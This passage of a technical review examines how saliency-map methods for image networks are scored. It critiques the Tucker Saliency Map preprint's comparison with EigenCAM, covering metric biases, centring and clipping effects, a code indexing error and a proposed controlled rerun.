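ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its parts is. Fake-CAM has perfect Coherency and almost no drop, but its Complexity of 100% brings its ADCC down to 0.01%. On VGG-16, Score-CAM gets 81.66% and Grad-CAM gets 53.52%.

ADCC prevents a method from scoring well by highlighting the whole image, but it is biased against large objects. Suppose a map is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, with perfect Coherency and no drop. If the object fills 10% of the image, the ADCC is 3/(2 + 1/0.9), or 96%. If it fills 70%, the ADCC falls to 56%, even though there is nothing wrong with the map. A method that always highlights too little may therefore do well on close-ups.

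Coherency and Complexity can be computed without a class, so both would work for EigenCAM and the Tucker methods on self-supervised networks. Bouayed and colleagues use neither metric, and their tables include no constant map for comparison.

### Which scores improve with area

Average Drop and the embedding error reach their best possible values when the map is all ones, which leaves the image unchanged. Brightening a map moves every pixel of the masked image closer to the original, so it usually improves both scores, although a network can react oddly to intermediate images. Average Increase can also rise as a map gets brighter, up to roughly the 50% expected by chance, but it falls to zero when the masked image equals the original.

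The finishing steps alone can change how much a map covers. Suppose a layer has one channel on a 7 × 7 grid, with a response of 10 at nine positions, 5 at twenty and 1 at the other twenty. There is only one possible channel weight, apart from its sign. If we rescale the channel as it is, the three levels become 1, 0.44 and 0, with an average brightness of 37%. If we subtract the mean of 4.29, clip the negative values and then rescale, they become 1, 0.125 and 0, with an average of 23%. The second map hides more of the image and will probably do worse on Average Drop and embedding error, although the weights and the order of the positions are the same. (Clipping can create ties, but here it doesn't.)

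Marking more area raises mIoU only up to a point. Suppose an object fills 30% of the picture. A map that marks a third of the object and no background scores 33%. Marking exactly the whole object scores 100%, adding an equal area of background lowers the score to 50%, and marking the entire picture scores 30%, the object's share of the area. A method that marks too little can therefore raise its score by marking a larger area. Any mIoU should be compared with the score for marking everything, which is the average share of the pictures that the objects fill.

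The threshold matters for the same reason. Bouayed and colleagues use 0.5 for their main results and also try values from 0.4 to 0.9, excluding lower ones as irrelevant for segmentation. In the one-channel example, a threshold of 0.5 marks nine positions in both the centred and uncentred maps. Lowering it to 0.4 marks 29 positions in the uncentred map but still nine in the centred one. Scores at a fixed threshold therefore depend on brightness as well as location, and a dim map may need a threshold well below 0.4 to show the same region. It would be fairer to choose the best threshold for each method using a separate set of images.

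The preprint's formula for the mask also contains a mistake. It marks a pixel as salient if the map is *less than or equal to* the threshold, which selects the dark parts, so a map that outlined the object perfectly would score zero. The mistake is probably in the text and not in the experiments, because Bouayed and colleagues say that higher-scoring maps cover more of the objects, and the reversed rule would tend to give such maps lower scores. The preprint includes no code for this score, so anyone reusing it should use "greater than" and compare with the journal version.

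Even a correct mIoU measures only whether the map finds objects, and a network may rely on something else. In a photograph of a gymnast, Bouayed and colleagues observe that the maps for classifiers highlight the gymnast and the balance beam, while those for self-supervised networks also highlight the crowd behind her. They attribute this to the training objective, because the background helps a self-supervised network tell pictures apart. If they are right, a faithful map for a self-supervised network should include background, and a score based on object outlines may penalise it.

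### Scoring one network with another

Self-supervised networks have no class probabilities, so Average Drop and Average Increase require a separate classifier. Bouayed and colleagues compute the map from the self-supervised network, mask the image with it, and pass the masked image to a network trained with labels. They use a supervised ResNet-50 for four of their five self-supervised networks and a supervised ConvNeXt for the fifth, because the architectures match. But a supervised ResNet-50 and a self-supervised one have different weights because they were trained differently, so they are different networks for the purpose of scoring.

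Average Drop measures whether the map keeps the parts of the picture that a classifier needs to recognise the labelled object, which is useful if the map will be used for cropping. It does not measure whether the self-supervised network used those parts. Careful outlines drawn by hand around every object, without running the network, would probably get a good score. If the network encoded mostly the crowd in a picture labelled as a gymnast, a map that accurately showed only the crowd would hide the gymnast from the classifier and score poorly.

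There is some evidence that classifiers and networks trained with other objectives rely on different parts of an image. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) compared saliency maps for encoders trained on images of handwritten digits. One encoder came from a classifier and the others from networks that learned to reconstruct, denoise or fill in the images. The correlations between the classifier's maps and the others were 0.44, 0.40 and 0.32, about the same as among the other encoders. The networks were small and the images simple, but the results make it hard to assume that a classifier can stand in for a network with another objective.

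A linear probe would be a better choice. It takes the self-supervised network's encoding as input, so its class probabilities would at least depend on how that network encodes the masked image.

The embedding error is the only one of the four scores that runs the masked image through the self-supervised network itself. It depends on the scale of the encodings, so doubling every number in them quadruples the error without changing anything important. For EigenCAM alone, the published errors range from 0.00025 to 0.096 across the five networks. The errors can therefore be used to rank methods on one network, but not to determine which network has the better maps.

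### Label-free tests that control for area

Two papers had already done much of the work of evaluating saliency maps on self-supervised convolutional networks when Bouayed and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no framework for it existed.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the M most important pixels with a neutral baseline and measure how far the encoding moves. Here a larger shift is better, because removing important pixels should change the encoding. They repeat this for several values of M and compare the result with removing M pixels at random, which shows how much of the shift comes from damaging the image at all. Every method removes the same number of pixels, so no method can score higher by highlighting more of the image.

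Crabbé and van der Schaar tested an autoencoder on digits, another on heartbeat recordings, and a self-supervised ResNet-18 on small photographs. Altering the first few pixels moved the encoding sharply, and it moved more slowly after that, but always much further than with random pixels. The maps in these tests came from ordinary gradient methods. To apply these methods without labels, they replaced the class score with the inner product of the original and altered images' encodings, a single number that a gradient method can work with.

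*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to make saliency maps and a way to score them. It masks the image at random 3,000 times and records how similar each masked image's encoding is to the original image's encoding. A pixel's importance is the average similarity, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each mask. RELAX measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two encodings, which ignores their lengths and so avoids the scale problem of the squared distance.

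The method needs 3,000 passes through the network, while EigenCAM needs one. Its paper states that 3,000 masks keep the error in each pixel's importance below 0.01 with a probability of 99%, but the paper's own bound requires ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 masks, for that accuracy. With 3,000 masks, the bound guarantees an error below about 0.03. The true error may well be smaller, since the bound is a worst case.

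To score the maps, Wickstrøm and colleagues merge the outlines of all objects in a picture into one, as there is no class to choose. One of their scores, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the k brightest pixels that fall inside the merged outline, where k is the number of pixels it encloses. This score needs no threshold and does not reward brightness itself. For a self-supervised ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC photographs, RELAX scored 54.2% and the plain gradient 41.2%. They also measure faithfulness with a separate classifier, AlexNet, rather than the ResNet-50s they explain, so that score has the same weakness as Average Drop in the Tucker study.

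Thirteen people then chose the best explanation for each of ten pictures. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, and a version that leaves out uncertain regions got 29. Some participants said they preferred RELAX's focus on whole objects to the edges that gradient methods show. That focus can make a map pleasant to read, but people can't tell by looking at a map which pixels the network used.

### Randomising the network

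Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map's visual appeal can be misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. If a map explains what the network has learned, randomising the weights should change it. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. The Guided Backpropagation maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't need a network.

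A second test checked whether the maps from properly trained networks differed from those of networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise. This test makes little sense for networks trained without labels, but the weight test applies to them directly.

Randomising the classifier's final layer cannot change an EigenCAM or Tucker map, because the map comes from an earlier layer. The test becomes informative when the randomisation reaches the layer that supplies the feature maps. Even random filters respond to contrast and edges, so the strongest direction in a random network's features might still trace the main object. If it did, a good mIoU would be weak evidence that the map reflects what the network learned in training.

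Whether a comparison keeps or ignores signs can decide its result. Adebayo and colleagues found that, for some methods, pixel rankings stayed similar when they ignored signs but became unrelated almost at once when they kept them. The Tucker Saliency Map takes absolute values, so a comparison should use its finished maps, not the signed maps they are computed from.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement, and the result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that ordinary tasks confound the comparison, because the object that determines the label may also be the only prominent thing in the picture. It proposes putting two objects in each picture and training one network to recognise the first and another the second. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on such tasks. Unlike ordinary photographs, these tasks also give a rough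 idea of the right answer.

### Current recommendations

Recent work has not settled on one score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better measures, but still relies on ADCC, Average Increase and ADD, which measures how much the class probability falls when the network receives only the parts of the image that the map leaves out. Coverage can inflate ADD too. A map of all ones leaves nothing out, so the network receives an empty image and the class probability will usually fall sharply.

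*Not All CAMs Are Complete* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) judges gradient-based maps by infidelity, the mismatch between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs when the input is perturbed. The paper proves that the weights with the lowest infidelity must satisfy completeness, meaning that the importance values add up to the output, apart from a constant. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's label-free version, the values add up to the squared length of the encoding. Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 removes the units needed for such a sum, so completeness would have to be tested on the raw map.

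Randomisation is also still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its network layer by layer and reports both rank and ordinary correlations with the original maps. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau suggest another kind of check in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, showing that most class activation methods can mark parts of an image as important even when those parts cannot affect the network's output. EigenCAM and the Tucker methods seem vulnerable to this error because they don't account for how later layers use each position.

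The test by Crabbé and van der Schaar seems to be the most convincing one available for label-independent maps, provided it is run on the network under study with the same number of pixels for every method. For comparisons across networks, it should also use cosine similarity. Random pixels and a constant map are easy to add as baselines. If a paper reports Average Drop or embedding error at all, it should also give the average brightness of the maps.

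## The published comparison of Tucker saliency maps with EigenCAM

Bouayed and colleagues tested the Tucker methods and their SVD counterparts on eight networks. The Tucker Saliency Map (TSM) beat EigenCAM in 25 of the 26 reported comparisons between them. Full-size Tucker and flattening give the same channel weights for the same array, so TSM's lead must come from another difference between the two procedures. The 2024 preprint includes enough of its code to narrow down the possible causes.

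The numbers and code below come from the preprint. ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists the journal version without a link to code, though it has such links for many papers from the same journal and year. The preprint's appendix is therefore the best evidence of how Bouayed and colleagues computed the maps.

### Networks, layers and images

Three of the networks learned from labelled images: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and VGG-16. The other five learned without labels, in four different ways:

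- **MoCo v2** learns to match two altered copies of a picture and to tell them apart from other pictures.
- **SwAV** learns to assign both copies to the same clusters.
- **Barlow Twins** makes each entry of the encoding agree between the copies and keeps different entries uncorrelated.
- **VICRegL** also compares local features of the copies. It appears twice, once as a ResNet-50 and once as a ConvNeXt.

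The first three of these are also ResNet-50s. Bouayed and colleagues rescaled all images to 224 × 224 pixels. They computed Average Drop, Average Increase and the embedding error on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and mIoU on the 1,449 Pascal VOC validation images that have outlines.

The comparison used feature maps from the last block of the ResNets and from the end of the convolutional part of VGG-16 and the supervised ConvNeXt. For the VICRegL ConvNeXt, it instead used the output of a layer inside the last block, a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. The two ConvNeXts therefore differ in the kind of layer as well as in training, which makes it risky to compare their results.

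### Networks trained with labels

The table gives the scores that Bouayed and colleagues report for Average Drop (lower is better) and Average Increase (higher is better), both in per cent.

| Network and score | Grad-CAM | EigenCAM | TSM | Multivec-EigenCAM | MTSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Average Drop | 13.01 | 38.51 | 16.86 | 22.69 | 16.27 |
| ConvNeXt, Average Drop | 32.49 | 36.24 | 30.85 | 37.93 | 31.78 |
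| VGG-16, Average Drop | 17.58 | 47.32 | 26.74 | 25.64 | 22.02 |
| ResNet-50, Average Increase | 44.52 | 21.41 | 37.27 | 30.43 | 37.24 |
| ConvNeXt, Average Increase | 14.67 | 9.69 | 9.36 | 9.92 | 9.16 |
| VGG-16, Average Increase | 40.32 | 17.11 | 27.50 | 27.50 | 30.65 |

On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, TSM closes much of the gap between EigenCAM and Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM is given the correct class and TSM is not. On ConvNeXt, TSM has a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, only OptiCAM, which optimises the map separately for each image, has a lower Average Drop on ConvNeXt than TSM. TSM does worse than EigenCAM on only one of the 26 scores, Average Increase on ConvNeXt, and only slightly.

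Adding the later vectors did not always help. On ConvNeXt, both multivector methods have a higher (worse) Average Drop than their single-vector versions, although Bouayed and colleagues write that the multivector methods improve on them.

The full comparison also includes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which assign importance to individual pixels. Their Average Drop is above 93% on all three networks. Bouayed and colleagues suggest that class activation maps do better than such methods because they highlight larger, contiguous regions. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that a speckled map gets a worse score whether or not the speckles are in the right places.

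The table's Average Increase of 16.66% for HiResCAM on ConvNeXt looks like an error. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses the gradient at each position instead of its average. ConvNeXt averages each channel over all positions after this layer, so the gradient is the same everywhere and the two methods should produce identical maps. The table gives them the same Average Drop but different Average Increases. This number does not affect the comparison of Tucker with EigenCAM.

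### Networks trained without labels

The four self-supervised ResNet-50s gave broadly similar results, so the table shows their averages, with the ConvNeXt listed separately. All figures are percentages.

| Network and score | EigenCAM | TSM | Multivec-EigenCAM | MTSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s, Average Drop | 38.56 | 19.33 | 18.18 | 15.79 |
| ResNet-50s, Average Increase | 32.97 | 45.47 | 45.43 | 46.66 |
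| ResNet-50s, mIoU | 22.96 | 31.29 | 32.71 | 36.61 |
| ConvNeXt, Average Drop | 40.71 | 17.42 | 17.10 | 17.87 |
| ConvNeXt, Average Increase | 9.93 | 13.26 | 15.85 | 13.51 |
| ConvNeXt, mIoU | 22.65 | 36.69 | 26.61 | 37.00 |

EigenCAM comes last in every row. Multivec-EigenCAM, which flattens the feature maps, beats TSM in 13 of the 20 comparisons across five networks and four scores, including a lower Average Drop on four of the networks. These results only partly support the conclusion by Bouayed and colleagues that the two Tucker methods are superior to the two SVD methods. In their main results, at a threshold of 0.5, Multivec-EigenCAM also has a higher mIoU than TSM on two of the ResNet-50s (32.35 against 27.91, and 33.19 against 28.47). These results do not support their claim that TSM and MTSM match the object outlines better than either SVD method, whichever self-supervised network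 produced the maps.

The scores disagree sharply on the ConvNeXt, where Multivec-EigenCAM has the lowest Average Drop but an mIoU ten points below that of the Tucker methods. A map that is moderately bright over most of the picture would give this combination, because it leaves the image recognisable without outlining anything.

Oddly, across the two tables, MTSM maps score about the same whether they come from a supervised ResNet-50 or from one trained without labels, even though the classifier used to score them is always a supervised ResNet-50. Maps from the supervised network have an Average Drop of 16.27%, and those from the four self-supervised networks have 16.38%, 13.89%, 16.58% and 16.30%.

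For Average Increase, the foreign maps do better, scoring between 46.4% and 47.0%, against 37.24% for MTSM on the supervised network and 44.52% for Grad-CAM, which is given the correct class. A plausible reason is that the foreign maps hide little of the image, since a network trained without labels is unlikely to locate the pixels the classifier relies on better than Grad-CAM does. The nearly all-white Fake-CAM of Poppi and colleagues scored a similar 47.54% with a ResNet-50 on the same set of images, though differences in masking could account for part of the resemblance.

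### What "approximately 50%" refers to

Measured as a relative reduction in Average Drop, TSM's improvement over EigenCAM is 56% on ResNet-50, 15% on ConvNeXt and 43% on VGG-16.

For VGG-16, Bouayed and colleagues give a different number, describing the change in Average Drop from 47.32% to TSM's 26.96% (26.74% in their table) as "a 56.97% improvement". But 26.96/47.32 is 0.5697, so 56.97% is the part of the drop that remains. The same calculation would give improvements of 44% on ResNet-50 and 85% on ConvNeXt, so the network where TSM helped least would appear to have gained the most.

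The self-supervised networks fit the claim better. Average Drop falls by 45% to 57% and the embedding error by 32% to 73%, while Average Increase rises by 26% to 47% and mIoU by 25% to 62%. Across all 26 scores, the relative improvement ranges from −3% to 74%, with a median of about 45%, and ten scores improve by at least 50%. A 50% improvement is therefore roughly right as a summary, but the stronger claim in the preprint's conclusion, that it holds "on all tested metrics and models", is wrong.

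Multivec-EigenCAM poses a bigger problem for the tensor argument because it achieves a similar improvement without a tensor decomposition. It cuts EigenCAM's Average Drop by 49% to 58% on the self-supervised networks, by 41% on ResNet-50 and by 46% on VGG-16. It fails to help only on the supervised ConvNeXt.

### Differences apart from the decomposition

Bouayed and colleagues ran the existing class activation methods with pytorch-grad-cam. Taking the library's EigenCAM, which centres and clips, as the baseline, and the printed code for the other three, the methods compare as follows:

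| | EigenCAM | TSM | Multivec-EigenCAM | MTSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | SVD | Tucker | SVD | Tucker |
| Subtracts channel means | yes | no | yes | no |
| Negative map values | set to zero | absolute value | absolute value | absolute value |
| Number of maps | one | one | all | all |

TSM differs from EigenCAM in three ways, including the decomposition. Multivec-EigenCAM differs from EigenCAM in two ways, as it uses more singular vectors and takes absolute values instead of clipping. Bouayed and colleagues credit the extra singular vectors with the whole improvement, but the switch to absolute values may also have contributed.

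Multivec-EigenCAM and MTSM are the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, since both take absolute values and use all the vectors. Between them, the Tucker method's lead in Average Drop shrinks from 56% to 28% on the supervised ResNet-50 and from 43% to 14% on VGG-16. On the supervised ConvNeXt the lead is 16%, about the same as TSM's 15% lead over EigenCAM. On the self-supervised ResNet-50s it is between 10% and 15%, and on the self-supervised ConvNeXt MTSM is 5% worse. Even the remaining lead may not come from the Tucker decomposition, because the two methods also differ in centring.

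### What centring does to the first vector

With features from a ReLU, the uncentred first map has the same sign everywhere. To see why, take any unit weight vector w and replace each weight by its absolute value. The new vector still has length 1. Because no activation is negative, at every position

|w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_C F_C| ≤ |w₁|F₁ + |w₂|F₂ + … + |w_C|F_C

The map on the right therefore has at least as much energy as the one on the left. A first singular vector is a unit vector whose map has the most energy, so one without negative weights always exists. If σ₁ > σ₂, this vector is unique up to sign, so its weights must be all non-negative or all non-positive, and so must the map's values.

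Bouayed and colleagues argue that taking absolute values helps TSM by bringing out negative contributions. TSM as defined has no negative contributions for the ResNets and VGG-16, so the argument does not apply to them. It could apply to the ConvNeXts, whose features have both signs.

Centring removes this property. It also removes a large part of the energy, as a small example shows. Let two channels respond at four positions with

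```
channel 1:   5   3   4   4
channel 2:   4   4   5   3
```

Both channels are active everywhere and vary little. The channel singular vectors are the eigenvectors of AAᵀ, the table of inner products between channels. Subtracting the channel means m from a matrix with N positions changes this table to AAᵀ − N·mmᵀ. Here both means are 4 and N is 4:

```
  AAᵀ          N·mmᵀ        centred
66   64       64   64       2    0
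64   66   −   64   64   =   0    2
```

The uncentred table has eigenvalues of 130 and 2, so its singular values are 11.40 and 1.41. The first singular value's share of their sum is 11.40/12.82, or 0.89. After centring, both eigenvalues are 2 and both singular values are 1.41, so the share is 0.50. The first direction's share of the energy falls from 98% to 50%.

The uncentred first vector gives the two channels equal weights, and the map is proportional to (9, 7, 9, 7), which peaks at the first and third positions. The centred matrix has no unique first vector because its two singular values are equal. One valid choice is channel 1 alone, which gives the map (1, −1, 0, 0), and another is channel 2 alone, which gives (0, 0, 1, −1). Real feature maps will rarely have exactly equal values, but a smaller gap between the first two singular values still makes the first vector more sensitive to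 small changes in the image.

ReLU features tend to behave like this example. Their channel means are non-negative and often large, and the mean vector m points in roughly the same direction as u₁. Subtracting N·mmᵀ therefore mainly reduces the energy in the first direction and barely changes the later ones, so the first singular value no longer dominates the sum.

This pattern appears in the preprint's plots of singular values, where the first Tucker vector has the larger share on most networks. Centring alone would make the plots differ if Bouayed and colleagues took the SVD values from code like the Multivec-EigenCAM listing, which centres the data, and the Tucker values from code like the MTSM listing, which does not.

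Centring can also raise the first singular value's share. If one channel has values (2, 0, 2, 0) and another is 1 everywhere, the share is 0.72 without centring. Centring sets the second channel to zero and raises the share to 1. So centring should lower the share on most images with large means, but not on every image. Only a rerun could confirm that centring accounts for the whole difference.

The same mechanism would explain why the later vectors help Multivec-EigenCAM more than MTSM. On the self-supervised ResNet-50s, MTSM's Average Drop is 5% to 23% lower than TSM's, while Multivec-EigenCAM's is 49% to 57% lower than EigenCAM's. Without centring, the first map already includes the average activation pattern. Centring removes that pattern from every map, and the remaining variation spreads over more directions.

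### Clipping and absolute values

A centred map sums to zero over the positions, so its positive and negative values have equal total magnitude. Setting the negative values to zero therefore discards half of the map's total absolute value for every image.

Suppose the value with the largest magnitude in the map is positive and the smallest magnitude is close to zero. The clipped and absolute-value versions then have the same maximum, and rescaling divides both by about the same number. The clipped map ends up with half the average brightness of the absolute one. Replacing clipping with the absolute value could therefore make EigenCAM's maps about twice as bright, without changing the decomposition or adding vectors.

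Uncentred maps of ReLU features also come out brighter than centred and clipped ones. Imagine using the same channel weights in both cases, so that only the finishing steps differ. TSM's rescaling turns a value t into

(t − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

while clipping at the average and rescaling turns it into

(t − average) / (maximum − average), or zero if t is below the average.

The first expression is never smaller than the second, because subtracting a larger number from both the numerator and denominator of such a fraction cannot increase it. TSM's map is then at least as bright at every position. In practice, centring also changes the weights, so TSM's map can be darker at some positions, but it should still tend to be brighter.

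This agrees with what Bouayed and colleagues saw in the pictures. They observe that TSM and MTSM highlight more regions than the SVD methods "and with higher confidence", for instance in a photograph of a bedroom. They also observe that EigenCAM misses much of a man in a stadium and the audience behind a gymnast, and conclude that it can mislead users because it highlights fewer regions. If the missing regions were below the map's average, EigenCAM did respond to them, but the clipping then deleted them. Neither the pictures nor the scores can show whether the network relied on those regions.

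Taking absolute values of a centred map makes the positions furthest below the average bright, so a strongly uniform background can light up along with the object. Masking then hides less of the image, which improves the Average Drop but may not improve the match with the object's outline. This may explain why Multivec-EigenCAM has a low mIoU on the self-supervised ConvNeXt despite its excellent Average Drop.

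The supervised ConvNeXt fits this pattern less well. On that network, Multivec-EigenCAM did slightly worse than EigenCAM on Average Drop, even though it uses absolute values and extra vectors. Perhaps the network's last layer responds strongly in the background, or the extra maps disturb the classifier in some other way. The published numbers are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Did the experiments use the printed code?

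The TSM and MTSM listings select rows of the channel factor from TensorLy where the formulas use columns, and this error could affect the scores more than any of the differences above. The TSM listing should use `VT[:, :, 0]` instead of `VT[:, 0]`.

For the last layer of ResNet-50, at least 1,999 of the factor's 2,048 columns are arbitrary. The 49 columns that depend on the image each have length 1, so their squared entries add up to 49, an average of 0.024 for each of the 2,048 rows. Each row also has length 1, so on average about 98% of its squared length comes from arbitrary columns. For VGG-16, with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, the share is about 90%.

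That sounds fatal, but the standard routine does not fill the columns at random. LAPACK, which NumPy uses, first simplifies a tall matrix with a series of reflections, and the unused columns are left over from these. The smallest case is a single position with three channels, whose activations are 1, 2 and 2. The reflection matrix is

```
−1/3   −2/3   −2/3
−2/3    2/3   −1/3
−2/3   −1/3    2/3
```

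Its first column is the correct channel vector with the sign reversed, and the other two columns are filler. But a reflection matrix is symmetric, so the first row contains the same numbers as the first column. The wrong index happens to return the right weights. (TensorLy then reverses the sign of the first column, which changes only one of the three weights in the row.)

With 49 positions there are 49 reflections, and their product Q is no longer symmetric. It has the form Q = I − VTVᵀ, where V has 49 columns and T is a 49 × 49 matrix. Split Q after its 49th row and 49th column into four blocks, with Q₁₁ at the top left, Q₁₂ at the top right and Q₂₁ at the bottom left. Eliminating V and T gives

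Q₁₂ = (I − Q₁₁)(I − Q₁₁ᵀ)⁻¹ Q₂₁ᵀ

If the first 49 channels have little weight in these directions, Q₁₁ is small and Q₁₂ is close to Q₂₁ᵀ. The filler in the first row is then nearly the same as the first column of Q. Up to sign, that column is the first column of the matrix that the algorithm decomposes, scaled to length 1. In the last pass of HOOI, the matrix's first column is a vector of channel averages, weighted by the leading row and column patterns. For ReLU features with one dominant direction, this vector should be close to u₁.

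So the faulty listing may produce nearly the right TSM map on a ResNet-50. If the weights are spread evenly over the channels, the cosine between the row and the list of averages should be roughly 0.98 for ResNet-50 and 0.92 for VGG-16, which has 512 channels. A few very strong channels among the first 49, or an SVD routine that fills the columns differently, could spoil the approximation. For MTSM, the later rows would approximate other perpendicular directions, which need not be the singular vectors in the formula.

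It is unknown whether the experiments used this code. The listings may be a copy tidied for the appendix, with a mistake that the original did not have. The good scores do not prove that the original was correct, since the faulty version could score well too. The authors could say which version they used, and whether they centred the data for the plots, on the paper's page on OpenReview, a site for open peer review, which is linked from the paper's ML Anthology entry.

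### The price in processing time

Bouayed and colleagues blame the Tucker decomposition for the roughly 2.5-fold processing time of their methods and plan to reduce it in future work.

A full-size decomposition needs no optimising, because the map can be computed without Tucker or the channel weights. The uncentred first map is σ₁v₁, where v₁ is the first eigenvector of AᵀA, the table of inner products between positions. For the last layer of ResNet-50, this table is 49 × 49. Computing it takes 49 × 49 × 2,048 multiplications, or about 4.9 million, compared with roughly four billion for the network to process the image. The Tucker code builds a 2,048 × 2,048 factor, with 4.2 million entries, several times and then uses one line of it.

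The same shortcut works for the multivector methods. MTSM's formula combines 49 maps, each an eigenvector of the small table multiplied by its singular value. MTSM's code listing loops over all 2,048 directions, although at most 49 of them have a weight above zero, apart from rounding error.

### A rerun to separate the causes

The experiment that would settle most of this is not difficult. For each image, record the feature map tensor once, and compute every map from that same array. Then vary one thing at a time:

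| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Channel means | kept or subtracted |
| Negative map values | clipped or made absolute |
| Singular vectors | first only or all |

This makes eight maps, all from the matrix SVD. Each clipped map also needs either a stated rule for choosing its sign or scores for both signs. On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two of the eight maps are identical, because clipping and taking absolute values give the same result for an uncentred first map with the right sign.

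Tucker would serve as a check, because TSM with the correct column index should match the uncentred SVD map with absolute values, up to rounding. A few hundred images would be enough to confirm this. If the maps differed by more than rounding error on images with a clear gap between σ₁ and σ₂, either the code or the proof of equivalence would be wrong. TSM and MTSM as printed, with the row index, should run on all the images as two further methods.

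The published scores can then indicate which version of the code the experiments used. If only the correct TSM reproduces the published Average Drop of 16.86% on ResNet-50, the experiments probably used correct code and the appendix has a misprint. If only the row version reproduces it, they probably used the faulty code. With 50,000 images, even small differences between the two should be visible, provided that the rerun first reproduces the published Grad-CAM score of 13.01% with the same masking and pretrained weights. If it doesn't, the masking or the weights differ, and the scores can't identify which code was used.

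Comparing the uncentred and centred maps, with absolute values taken in both, measures the effect of centring. Comparing the two centred first maps measures the effect of clipping. Clipping matters a lot after centring and hardly at all without it, so these effects need not add up to the full difference between EigenCAM and TSM, and all the combinations are needed.

Three baselines would show how much the decomposition contributes: a constant map, a map from random non-negative channel weights, and the energy map, which sums the squared channels at each position. If the energy map scores as well as MTSM, the results don't justify using either the singular vectors or the tensor.

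The rerun should also remove the effect of brightness, for example by replacing the values in each map with their ranks. Every map on a 7 × 7 grid would then have the same 49 brightness levels, and the maps would differ only in where those levels appear. Ties in the clipped maps can be broken at random. If TSM's lead over EigenCAM disappears after ranking, it came from differences in brightness. If it persists, the uncentred weights rank the positions better, at least as measured with the classifier.

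The preprint gives averages without any measure of uncertainty. For Average Increase, the standard error on 50,000 images is at most 0.22 points, so most of the published gaps are far too large to be sampling noise, but TSM's deficit of 0.33 points on the supervised ConvNeXt is borderline. Computing the differences image by image would make the comparison more precise. The results for the self-supervised networks would also be easier to interpret if the maps were tested on the network they are meant to explain, with the same number of pixels removed for every method.

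The eight settings, two row versions and three baselines require 13 masked passes per ImageNet image, or 650,000 passes per network. Including the ranked versions doubles that number, which is still a modest amount of computation for a single graphics card.

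## Other tensor decompositions of activations and what they add

The Tucker Saliency Map uses one column of the channel factor and ignores the row patterns, the column patterns and the core. A channel unfolding doesn't provide any of these, so they might give Tucker decomposition an advantage over flattening. They add little for a single image but can show something new for many images. The best evidence comes from networks that generate images.

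### Reading an entry of the core

The square of a core entry is the energy of its combination of channel direction, row pattern and column pattern. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, channel 1 has 3 and 4 in its top row, and channel 2 has 2 at its bottom left. The largest core entry, 4.98, combines channel 1, the top row and the column pattern (0.66, 0.75), and accounts for 86% of the energy.

On its own, that entry would put about 3.3 and 3.7 in the top row. The entry of −0.40, which has the same channel and row patterns but the column pattern (0.75, −0.66), changes these to 3 and 4. The negative entry only corrects the shape here, so a negative entry need not mean that a channel was suppressed anywhere. Its sign is arbitrary too, because flipping the sign of a column pattern flips the sign of every core entry that uses it. It is safer to read all the entries for one channel direction together.

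But together those entries are that channel direction's map in another form, and the SVD of the flattened matrix already gives the map. So for one image, the core contains no information about the channel directions that flattening misses. It can give a shorter description of the map, such as "a band across the top third", if a few patterns are enough.

### Rotating the factors

Suppose a truncated Tucker decomposition keeps k channel directions. Take any k × k orthogonal matrix R, use it to mix the directions, and mix the core in the opposite way:

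G ×₁ A⁽¹⁾ = (G ×₁ Rᵀ) ×₁ (A⁽¹⁾R)

The two sides are equal because RRᵀ = I, so the approximation and its error do not change. The row and column factors can be transformed in the same way.

Rotating the two channel directions of the 2 × 2 example by 45 degrees gives the weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The core slices become

```
                  channel direction 1     channel direction 2
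row pattern 1       3.52    −0.28            3.52    −0.28
row pattern 2       0.94     1.06           −0.94    −1.06
```

This version also reconstructs the tensor exactly, but each direction holds half the energy, and neither corresponds to a single channel. Someone who saw only this version might conclude that the network always combines the two channels.

Bouayed and colleagues write that starting HOOI from the HOSVD increases the chances of a unique solution, but all rotations fit equally well regardless of the starting point. HOOI returns particular columns only because the SVD at each step orders directions by energy. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that each column matches something the network uses as a unit.

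Quantities that depend only on the span of the kept directions are safer to interpret. One is the sum of the squared maps at each position, which in the example is 9 and 16 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row, both before and after the rotation. Kolda and Bader mention using this freedom differently, to choose a transformation that makes most core entries zero. This leaves fewer combinations to interpret, but the result depends on the chosen definition of simplicity.

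### CP terms are unique but harder to fit

The CP decomposition, which writes the tensor as a sum of terms with one pattern per mode, often has no such freedom. Joseph Kruskal gave a sufficient condition in 1977. Define the k-rank of a set of patterns as the largest number k such that *every* choice of k patterns from the set is linearly independent. An exact CP decomposition with R terms is unique if

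k-rank of channels + k-rank of rows + k-rank of columns ≥ 2R + 2

Unique here means up to the order of the terms and the scaling of the patterns within each term.

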